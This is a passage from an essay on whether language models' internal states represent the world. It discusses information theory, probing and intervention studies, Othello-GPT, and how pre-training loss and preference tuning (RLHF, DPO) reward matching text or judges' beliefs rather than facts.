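2. The document reduces this to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the station.
3. The stored answer is right if the document and the copying were both right, or if both were wrong and the errors cancelled out. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
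4. By the same formula, an answer that is right 82% of the time leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The model's state therefore carries about 0.32 bits.

The example involves many towns because mutual information requires something that varies. The single fact that Paris is the capital of France involves no uncertainty, but capitals vary across countries, and we can ask whether a model's states vary with them.

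The limit applies to all the text together, not to each document, so a model can be more reliable than any of its sources if they make their mistakes independently. With three independent documents about each town, a state that recorded the majority answer without error would be right 97% of the time and carry about 0.82 bits, more than any one document. But three websites that copied the same nonexistent Senate race from one another are no more reliable than one.

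When a model picks up patterns in descriptions, it also picks up indirect information about the things described, to the extent that the descriptions depend on them. The remaining part of Floridi and colleagues' objection is about who deserves credit for this. They accept that someone can learn about Paris from documents, without visiting it, by belonging to a community whose members maintain the connection between the name and the city. They object that a model has no experience of its own and doesn't take part in the community's practice of giving and asking for reasons. That may matter for meaning, but it doesn't reduce the 0.32 bits of information.

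The example does not show that the model's state is *about* railway stations. The state carries 0.53 bits of information about the document but only 0.32 about the town. In a chain of this form, a state can never carry more information about the world than about the text. If a state were about whatever it carried the most information about, a language model's states would be about text, just as the dog state would be about patterns of light on the retina.

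Mutual information also doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. A document that was wrong about 90% of towns would carry the same 0.53 bits, because we could reverse its answers. Yetman points out that the measure is symmetric, so the station carries as much information about the model's state as that state carries about the station. Yet nobody thinks the station represents the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that if representing the world means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from doing so. This is correct, but on that view almost anything can represent the world.

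### Why a matching structure is not enough

A map carries information about a city because the two have the same structure. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves relations among them, though the relation need not be the same on both sides. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, neurons called place cells each fire most when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Being active together, a relation between cells, corresponds to being near each other, a relation between places. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through the links between these cells before the rat sets off and so finds the shortest way to a goal. If that is right, the correspondence helps to explain why the rat reaches its goal.

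In a language model, the internal items are patterns of activation, which one can treat as points in a space, and the relations are the distances and directions between them. Some authors see this as an answer to the octopus thought experiment, because an octopus that has never come across a coconut might still form a set of states with the right structure.

Structural correspondences are easy to find. If we assign each of fifty books to a different US state and call two books "linked" when their states share a border, the links correspond perfectly to the borders, because we defined them that way. It helps to allow only relations that we haven't made up for the purpose, such as distance, but coincidences remain possible. Even if distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, as Williams imagines, the frog would not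 represent the asteroids.

Correspondence alone also cannot explain misrepresentation. Suppose a model's internal layout of cities places Lima north of Quito. The layout perfectly matches some other possible arrangement of cities, and correspondence alone gives no reason to judge it against the actual arrangement. Without such a reason, we cannot say that the model misplaces Lima.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, is more optimistic. He points out that software can produce a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples, by taking two sets of word vectors, each learned from text in a different language, and matching their shapes. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language. The result is good evidence that the shapes aren't accidental, and the obvious explanation is that speakers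 of both languages write about the same world. However, the matching only connects one set of representations with another. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing *weak* referential semantics, which links words to some representation of the world, from *strong* referential semantics, which links them to the world itself. He claims empirical support at least for the weak kind. He also thinks that structure doesn't fully explain reference, since proper names plausibly refer through chains of communication.

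Most defenders of structural accounts add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams, who draws on Shea, divides this into two conditions:

- *Causal sensitivity*: later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If neurons differ slightly in colour, their colours might correspond to something outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to such differences.
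- *Success relevance*: how well the system does at its tasks must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the external one. The frog's brain may well respond to distances between its own patterns of activity, but no match with asteroids helps it to catch flies.

Yetman denies that representation requires success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost every time, but it is still a map of Toronto. He therefore requires only that the information enable *robust* behaviour, which persists when conditions change slightly, whether or not it succeeds. The example seems less decisive than he suggests, because people made the map for finding their way, and this use could be what makes it a map of Toronto. The weaker condition is also enough for Yetman's purposes because he sets aside whether language models represent the world or only features of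 text. Success helps answer that question, since it can favour one of two structures that both match a model's states.

This choice between structures arises all the time with language models. If a model's states for colour words mirror the colours, they may do so because they mirror how people use colour words, which itself mirrors the colours. Williams argues that the match with the colours might then be a side effect that does not help explain the model's success.

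### Maps in the activations and maps in the word counts

One of the best-known correspondences comes from a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which Williams describes. They gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They then compared the resulting activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant under both of the study's methods of analysis.

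Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to read off latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations. Their six datasets covered places in the world, the United States and New York City, as well as historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes worked on names left out of their training, so their success is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Gurnee and Tegmark presented this as evidence against the view that models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

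Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this conclusion by running the same kind of probe on much simpler vectors. GloVe, an older program, gives each word one fixed vector that summarises the words it tends to appear with, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people who share a name have different vectors. Neither program does any further processing when it receives a name. The table compares these vectors with the two largest models he tested, on names for which all were available. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

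| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

A probe can therefore estimate a place's longitude reasonably well from word associations combined, even though no single word gives the longitude. For instance, places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

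Barenholtz also found that most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places into the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was only 0.36 for Llama-2, against 0.25 for Wikipedia2Vec and 0.07 for GloVe. When Barenholtz trained probes on all continents but one and tested them on the one left out, every probe did worse than guessing the average, whereas one would expect a real map to do better.

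These results show that we can't tell from a successful probe whether a model has learned more than the associations between words. They don't show that language models lack maps, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that they do. Whether Wikipedia2Vec matches Pythia depends on the measure, since Pythia's typical error is half as large. Wikipedia2Vec also has an advantage because it starts with the right article for each name, while a language model has to work out what the name refers to. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and larger models may do better within countries or on unfamiliar continents.

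Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations produce such tidy layouts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other in text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the probabilities of each word. Their main assumption is that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance in time or space between the things the words stand for, and C is some function of that distance. For the months, this means that how often two of them appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and his co-authors prove that a program which learns word vectors from these statistics will then give month number t a vector whose two largest components are proportional to

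cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12)

so that the twelve months lie on a circle in the right order. Years of history, which don't repeat, form an open curve instead. The authors found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to reproduce a spherical layout of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

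The circle of months survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often months appear with other months, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. A handful of very seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not help.

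This supports the third premise. People write "ski" near "December" because that is when there is snow where they live, so the seasons shape the word statistics that produce the vectors. But it also makes a circle or a map inside a model weaker evidence that the model represents months or places, because any model that learned the word statistics well would have these structures, whatever it used them for.

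### Intervening on the structure

To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers have to change it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what such experiments need to show. On her account, a pattern of activation represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
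- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Suppose a model judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it took "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers can test the first two criteria as they do for singular and plural subjects, by probing the activations and then altering them. Harding counts the activation for "waltzes" as incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the noun as a verb. This treatment is incorrect because of the task, for which Harding stipulates a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Since parts of speech are features of the input, her example doesn't raise the question of whether a model's states represent anything beyond text.

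Much of the experimental work concerns use, or what Williams calls causal sensitivity. He discusses a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and without this step it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers extracted the vector and added it in other contexts where the model was about to name a country. It often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". In other cases it only made the right capital more probable, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often for some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense. The study suggests that a fixed offset between two points, and not only the points themselves, can affect what a model does, which is the kind of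 sensitivity a structural account requires.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to find the directions in the activations of two models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, that corresponded to latitude and longitude. They then moved the activations for a city towards or away from the values that the probe associated with its true coordinates, and asked the model which country the city was in. Moving the activations away made the answers much worse, while moving them closer helped slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. Chen and colleagues concluded that language models learn and use an internal model of space.

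More recent interventions support the same conclusion. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-dimensional subspace of activations that corresponds to the positions of objects. The researchers shifted activations along a direction such as "right" and asked the model where the object was, using 100 samples for each of six spatial relations and their opposites. They conclude that the model uses this subspace when it answers, though "in front of" was harder to steer than simpler phrases such as "left of". In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), researchers replaced a model's activations partway through a task with activations from a different spatial situation, and its answers shifted towards that situation. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and small in the final layers. Removing individual features that seemed to concern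 space cut accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks that required following a series of spatial instructions, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

The comparison with unrelated features shows that the model needed those particular features and that the damage did not come from interference in general. Together these studies make a good case that language models are causally sensitive to some of their spatial structure, but they don't establish success relevance. A feature that helps a model answer questions about left and right might help because it fits how objects are arranged, or because it fits how people use the words "left" and "right".

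Williams makes the same criticism of Chen's study. Moving a city's activations away from its true coordinates probably also moves them away from the words that normally accompany its name. For example, moving Tokyo near the cities of Peru also moves it near "Lima" and "Andes". Either change could explain why the answers got worse.

### Setting geography against word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's success depends on a correspondence with the facts or with the statistics of words. Researchers would adjust the layout of the model's activations to fit the facts more closely, separately adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on the model's success. This requires cases in which the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model relies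 on a correspondence with actual capitals, then at some layer, moving "Australia" and "Canberra" into the relation that holds between other countries and their capitals should help more than doing the same for "Australia" and "Sydney". If it relies on word statistics, moving "Australia" and "Sydney" into that relation should help more.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Chen and colleagues changed the fit to geography but not the fit to word statistics. Barenholtz compared the two, but only by measuring what a probe could decode. He split Llama-2's activations for place names into a part predictable from simple word vectors and a remainder. Removing the predictable part lowered the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variation in random directions hardly changed it. A natural next step would be to alter each part separately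 and see how the model's answers change. Barenholtz calls for tests in which a property conflicts with the words that usually go with it, such as tests on places whose names suggest a different location.

Even if the experiment favoured the real capitals, a sceptic could say that the model relied on finer statistics than how often two words appear together, such as which words follow which phrases. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but after the words "The capital of Australia is", people mostly write "Canberra". Finer statistics agree more closely with what people believe, and usually with the facts, so an experimenter has fewer cases to test in which the statistics and the facts differ.

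The experiment also needs a measure of success, and Williams and Harding disagree about how to choose it. Harding is willing to stipulate the task, whereas Williams thinks the model's training determines the task. The models in Chen's study had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view Chen and colleagues should have tested whether their interventions made the models' predictions of text better or worse, not whether the models' answers about countries were true. For a chatbot trained on human preferences, he thinks true answers are the right measure. The same intervention could therefore support different conclusions about two models with very similar internal structure. A model trained only to predict text might also do this best by first inferring how things are and then inferring what people would write about them.

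## Success at predicting text

Pre-training compares a model's output only with text. It could still select for states that track the world, if tracking the world is a good way to predict text. Whether it selects for such states depends partly on how pre-training measures success.

### What the loss rewards

At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The *loss* at that position is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

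Over many documents, the average loss is what matters. Suppose that in a certain context token x comes next in a share p(x) of cases, and that the model gives it probability q(x). The expected loss, known as the *cross-entropy*, is

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

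Williams gives an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news doesn't spread for a while, and most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what most people write but is wrong about Poland. Suppose a developer trains a model on text from this period, in which 95% of the completions are "Warsaw" and 5% are "Kraków". The expected loss in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) is then as follows.

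| Probability of "Warsaw" | Probability of "Kraków" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

A model that strongly favours the true answer has about fourteen times the loss of one that matches the text, and training would push it back towards the false answer, "Warsaw". As Williams says, it makes no difference to pre-training if the most likely continuation is false.

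In pre-training, a prediction that matches the text lowers the loss even if the text is wrong about Poland. A frog, by contrast, gets no food from a pellet, however much it looks like a fly.

One might also doubt that training is a form of selection, because the algorithm calculates which way to move the weights, whereas mutations are random. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter, since training and natural selection both give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, because the weights' effect on the loss explains why they ended up as they are. It is harder to say which of the weights' effects determine their function.

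### The argument that only text matters

Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied teleosemantics to language models in 2021. Butlin argued that predicting missing words can't give a model functions that concern the world, because the task is about the probabilistic relations between words. Grindrod adds that Butlin has since changed his view. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, similarly argues that current models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that the activations of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together).

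Grindrod supports Butlin's earlier conclusion with a thought experiment about a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on enough of this language would plausibly become good at predicting the next token and could produce new text with patterns similar to the original. Since the language has no connection with the world, the model can't have succeeded by tracking what the words refer to. A model trained on English has the same objective, so Grindrod sees no reason to suppose that it succeeds in a different way.

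The thought experiment shows that next-token prediction doesn't require states that track the referents of words, but training on English may still produce them. Rats that learn by the same mechanism in two different mazes may end up with states that represent different things, because different things explained their success. Some process must also have produced the sentences of the artificial language, and if they are regular enough to predict, a model might do well by tracking the state of that process. For English, that process includes people and what they write about.

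Grindrod argues that a model trained only on raw text can learn more than facts about raw text, because statistical analysis often uncovers variables that aren't explicit in the data. For example, researchers have decoded parts of speech and grammatical roles from models whose training text had no such labels. But he is sceptical of the further step from features of language to things in the world.

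Teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining organisms without language, which selection shaped for activities such as feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the theory loses its explanatory force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. However, teleosemantics has long covered learning that serves no biological need, such as learning to press keys for points. If the theory fails for these systems, that is presumably because linguistic adequacy depends too little on how things are, which is Butlin's point.

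Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives yet another answer. He treats a language model as a model in the sense in which a city map or a physicist's equations for a pendulum are models, and holds that norms of appropriate use determine what such a thing represents. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which remains a map of Lisbon. Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that language models are not properly models of the world:

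- Their makers train them on texts. If the makers had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about it, as they do for models of molecules.
- Their makers call them models of language.
- Many of their tokens are fragments, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" into which some programs cut "undesired", and fragments don't stand for things in the world.

He also does not think that they represent English as a whole. Before training, developers remove duplicated paragraphs, texts with blacklisted words and pages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later training narrows the range further. He concludes that a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production", and that a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction about how an appropriate conversation would go. He does not count false statements as defects, because nobody designed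 the model to meet a standard of accuracy about the world.

The argument from fragments is weak. The letters of "Paris" don't stand for parts of Paris, yet the word refers to the city. The argument from filtering is better, and it also applies to the ICML paper, since a model learns the statistics of a collection that developers chose. But Ruyant mostly asks what people may properly infer from the model as a whole, and the states inside it could represent something else. Similarly, a novel may be about imaginary people even though the knowledge the novelist used to write it is about London.

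### Tracking the world in order to predict text

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next token is a language model's *proximate function*, and that this function sets a standard that concerns only language. They argue that a model can also have *ultimate functions*, which are broader goals, such as describing things accurately, that it achieves by predicting tokens.

In pre-training, if the argument works, accuracy is a means to prediction, though these terms suggest the reverse. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training on next words could select for states that track physical facts. According to teleosemantics, that would be enough for those states to represent the facts. Shea's machine on a line, for example, represented its position, though the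 feedback that shaped it came only from reaching the charger.

Compression is the main reason to expect such states. A program that compresses text can use a model's predictions to encode each token in −log₂ q bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. In the Kraków example, the best model would need about 0.29 bits per completion and the one that favours "Kraków" about 4.1. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2024 result by Delétang and colleagues that minimising the loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. They add that there are far more ways to describe the states of the world than there are states. Suppose people use 500 sentence frames to say which city is the capital of each of 200 countries. A model could memorise 100,000 sentences, or it could store 200 facts and 500 frames and combine them. The second method stores 700 items and also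 covers combinations the model has never read.

There is experimental evidence that training on prediction favours learning about hidden causes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on the output of artificial systems. These systems pass through hidden states and emit symbols at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. After training, the models' activations carried information about how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. They also carried more information about future symbols than predicting the next one required. The symbols mean nothing, so they are close to Grindrod's uninterpreted language, yet the models still learned about the process that produced them.

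Compression alone doesn't determine which hidden variable a state tracks. The 200 stored pairs of countries and cities could record which city is each country's capital, or which city people call the capital. In the period after Poland's change of capital, the shortest list that fits most of the text contains the pair "Poland, Warsaw".

The reply has to be that one sentence about Poland is not all that the model must predict. The 5% of writers who say "Kraków" are probably not a random sample. They include officials, diplomats and people who have just travelled to Warsaw and found a ministry closed. If the context always revealed whether the writer had heard the news, a model that kept track of this could bring its loss on the sentence down from 0.20 to almost zero. A state that tracked the move itself would also help with train timetables, embassy addresses and reports of confused visitors.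 Let W be the facts, T₁ the text that the model has read so far and T₂ the text it has to predict. The facts affect both:

T₁ ← W → T₂

The sceptic points out that once T₂ is fixed, W makes no further difference to the loss. But the model doesn't have T₂ when it makes its prediction. A state that uses T₁ to get W right will often lead the model to assign T₂ a higher probability, so training can keep the state because it gets W right.

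The sceptic can answer that the facts reach T₂ only through what writers notice and believe. Where belief and fact differ, a model does better to follow belief, as it does with most completions about Poland. This is correct, but a separate record of every writer's beliefs would be very long. It may take less space to store the facts, together with some information about who is out of date or badly informed. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Whether models work this way is an empirical question, and Chen and colleagues' interventions on geography don't settle it, because they didn't separate the facts from the word statistics.

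Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to limited domains because ordinary text is messy, and few of its subjects have strict rules that would reward a model for finding one particular hidden structure. They also cite McCoy and colleagues' finding that the statistics of the training text strongly affect what models do. They consider this compatible with their view, since a model could track the world through its sensitivity to text.

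### Tasks set by examples

Through *in-context learning*, a pre-trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3, a model trained only on text, received colour words paired with RGB values, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue ("cyan" is [0, 100, 100]). Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-3 could give suitable values for blues even when all the examples were reds. In a companion test, it had to use direction words to locate a single 1 in a grid of 0s. It succeeded with grids of new sizes, directions missing from the examples, and rotated grids in which the direction words no longer had their usual meanings. The rotated version makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was recalling answers from its training text.

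Coelho Mollo and Millière count the colour task as world-involving, because the right answer depends on how the world is. They draw on a theory that treats pre-training as *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Training adjusts the weights over a huge variety of implicit tasks, and the model adapts to a new task as it processes the prompt. According to a 2024 study by von Oswald and colleagues, models trained to predict sequences can develop an internal procedure that resembles training, in that it reduces error on the examples in the prompt step by step as the activations pass through the layers. If so, the examples might select activation patterns that suit the task.

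This stretches the word "selection", because the prompt contains correct answers but usually no feedback on anything the model has tried. If the model uses its errors on the examples to correct an internal quantity, it is learning briefly from feedback, and that process could supply a function. If the examples merely trigger an ability the model already had, any function must come from pre-training, which brings back the earlier dispute.

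It is also unclear how much the colour task involves the world beyond language. If English speakers swapped the words "cyan" and "olive", the right answers would change even though the colours stayed the same. The examples tie colour words to numbers, and a model could work out the rest of the answer from relations among colour words. Williams raised the same doubt about the match between other models' activations and the colours themselves.

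### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that predicting tokens can produce states that represent something other than tokens comes from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this language model in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 F4 E3", without giving it the rules or any description of a board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves gives only the squares where discs were placed, not these changes. After Black plays F5 and White plays D6, for example, the discs on E5 and D5 have both changed colour. To know which moves are legal, one has to know what is on each square.

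Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT learned to give high probabilities to legal moves, and that there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Li's team then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses a representation of the board. The activations presumably preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the position from that list. The researchers therefore altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the training data can't have contained the answers.

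Every game begins with one of four moves. In a further test, the researchers chose one of these moves and left all games that began with it out of the training data. The model did as well on those games as on the others.

In another 2023 study, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description of the same states. Particular directions in activation space corresponded to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. This makes sense because both players then follow the same rule, which is to trap *your* discs between two of *mine*. When Nanda's team flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves again changed to match.

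Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. The states arose because they enabled the model to predict legal moves across many games, and they are correct or incorrect depending on the position. An activation that encodes the disc on E5 as "mine" when the moves so far have made it "yours" misrepresents the board, even if the model's next prediction is a legal move.

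### A coherent board or many local rules

Later work complicated the claim that Othello-GPT had learned how the game works. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it predicts moves from the board position using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. One such rule might be that a move to C1 is legal if A1 is mine, B1 is yours and C1 is empty. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this as a possible reason to think that the model behaves less like a mind, since one might expect a mind to pursue its goals by applying a small set of rules to what it represents.

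In the same year Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests of whether a model has recovered the structure of a domain. They based the tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, in which two sequences lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. A model should therefore predict the same legal moves after any two sequences of Othello moves that reach the same position with the same player to move. They applied such tests to games, logic puzzles and navigation. Models that did well on earlier tests varied in how coherent their internal models were, and the results for city maps were poor.

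These findings count against the idea that good predictions show that a model has a single, consistent picture of its domain. They are weaker evidence against the claim about content, because Lin's rules take the contents of squares as inputs, so the model still has to keep track of the squares. Teleosemantics also doesn't require a system to combine its representations elegantly. A frog whose responses to prey came from a hundred separate reflexes could still be wrong about whether there was a fly.

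Incoherence would matter more if it affected the states for individual squares. If the state for E5 matched the disc there in some orders of play but regularly failed to match it in others that led to the same position, certain sequences of moves might explain its success better than the disc does. The probes' low error rate suggests that this is uncommon, at least in the games Li's team tested them on.

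### Whether the board counts as world

Goldstein and Levinstein think that Othello-GPT represents the game and doesn't merely predict the next word. They also point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language", in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. Learning such rules may be poor evidence that a model can represent physical processes. Ruyant would go further, as he says that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is a model of Go games rather than an agent playing Go, because its makers didn't train it on direct input from the world.

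A computer can generate lists of legal moves at random without a physical board. The "board" is then a set of facts determined by the moves and the rules together, much as a sentence and the rules of English determine whether its subject is singular. In information theory terms, knowing the moves and the rules leaves no uncertainty about the position.

Othello differs from the Poland case because a complete list of moves determines the position, whereas a million sentences can be wrong about a capital. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model would follow the text or the facts if the two disagreed. They do show that being trained only to predict tokens doesn't imply representing only which tokens appear together. The position after twenty moves is not a statistic of the training text, and on a teleosemantic account the model had states whose function was to track it. The ICML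 paper could still be right about models trained on ordinary text, but its claim would need support other than the training objective.

The Othello case would be more like the Poland case if a model were trained on records of games between people, kept by a scorekeeper who sometimes writes down the wrong square. The players would respond to the discs in front of them, so later moves would fit the real position rather than the recorded one. A model could then predict the record better by detecting errors in it. If probes and interventions showed that the model had a state for the real position and used it, it would be hard to say that this state tracked only the text. The state would be correct or incorrect according to where the discs were, or perhaps where the players thought they were.

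## Success as judged by people

Nobody checks whether a predicted sentence is true in pre-training, but in preference tuning people judge a model's replies against each other and can reject one because they think it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on this difference. However, preference tuning also makes the judges' opinions a standard of success, and those opinions are sometimes mistaken.

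### From a judge's choice to a change in the weights

The best-known form of preference tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It works like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A judge picks the better one, usually following guidelines that ask for replies to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and computes a score r(x,y).
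4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from the original model, so that it stays fluent.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the formula

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The predicted probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 90% if A's score is 2.2 higher. Judges take part only in step 2. After that, the reward model replaces them, and its only input is the text of the prompt and the reply.

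*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the judges' choices directly. Let y₁ be the reply that the judge preferred and y₂ the other one. Let π be the probability that the current model gives a reply, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

The expression in square brackets measures how much the probability of the preferred reply has risen relative to the other since tuning began, and β sets how strongly the method limits large changes to the model.

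Suppose that one reply says there is no Senate race in Missouri, another lists one, and the judge prefers the first. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the first reply and halves that of the second, the bracket rises to ln 4. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41. If the judge had read the faulty websites and preferred the second reply, the calculation would be the same with the replies exchanged, because the formula has no term for whether Missouri has a Senate race.

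Judges also disagree. If 90% of them prefer the same reply, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.9. With β = 0.5, the odds of that reply against the other have then risen 81-fold. A model that started with even odds would now produce the majority's reply rather than the other about 99% of the time, whether or not the majority was right.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training can give a model's states functions that concern the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

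1. Developers ask judges to prefer factually accurate replies.
2. Whether a reply about a capital city is accurate depends on the world, not on how often words occur together.
3. States that carry information about capitals lead to accurate replies more often than states that don't.
4. Tuning therefore strengthens or preserves these states because of the information they carry.
5. So the states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they get a capital wrong.

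Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument beyond honesty, because they think that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world. Advice on fixing a leaking tap, for example, helps only if it stops the leak. This extension seems weaker, because judges usually rate how helpful such advice looks before anyone has tried it.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that RLHF, unlike pre-training, selects against inappropriate answers because of what they mean. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the states of a pre-trained model might already represent things without truth being part of their standard of correctness. Tuning that rewards truthfulness can make truth part of that standard, which turns the states into beliefs.

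Williams is right that meaning matters in a new way here, since a judge has to understand "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to reject it. But the rejection also depends on what the judge *believes* about Australia. Step 4 requires that the facts themselves explain which states survived, and so far only the judges' beliefs explain this.

### Judges who are wrong about one question in ten

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 factual questions, the judges all know the answers to 900 and share the same mistaken beliefs about the other 100. One version of a model always gives the true answer, and another always gives the answer the judges believe.

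| Version | Approved where judges are right | Approved where judges are wrong | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
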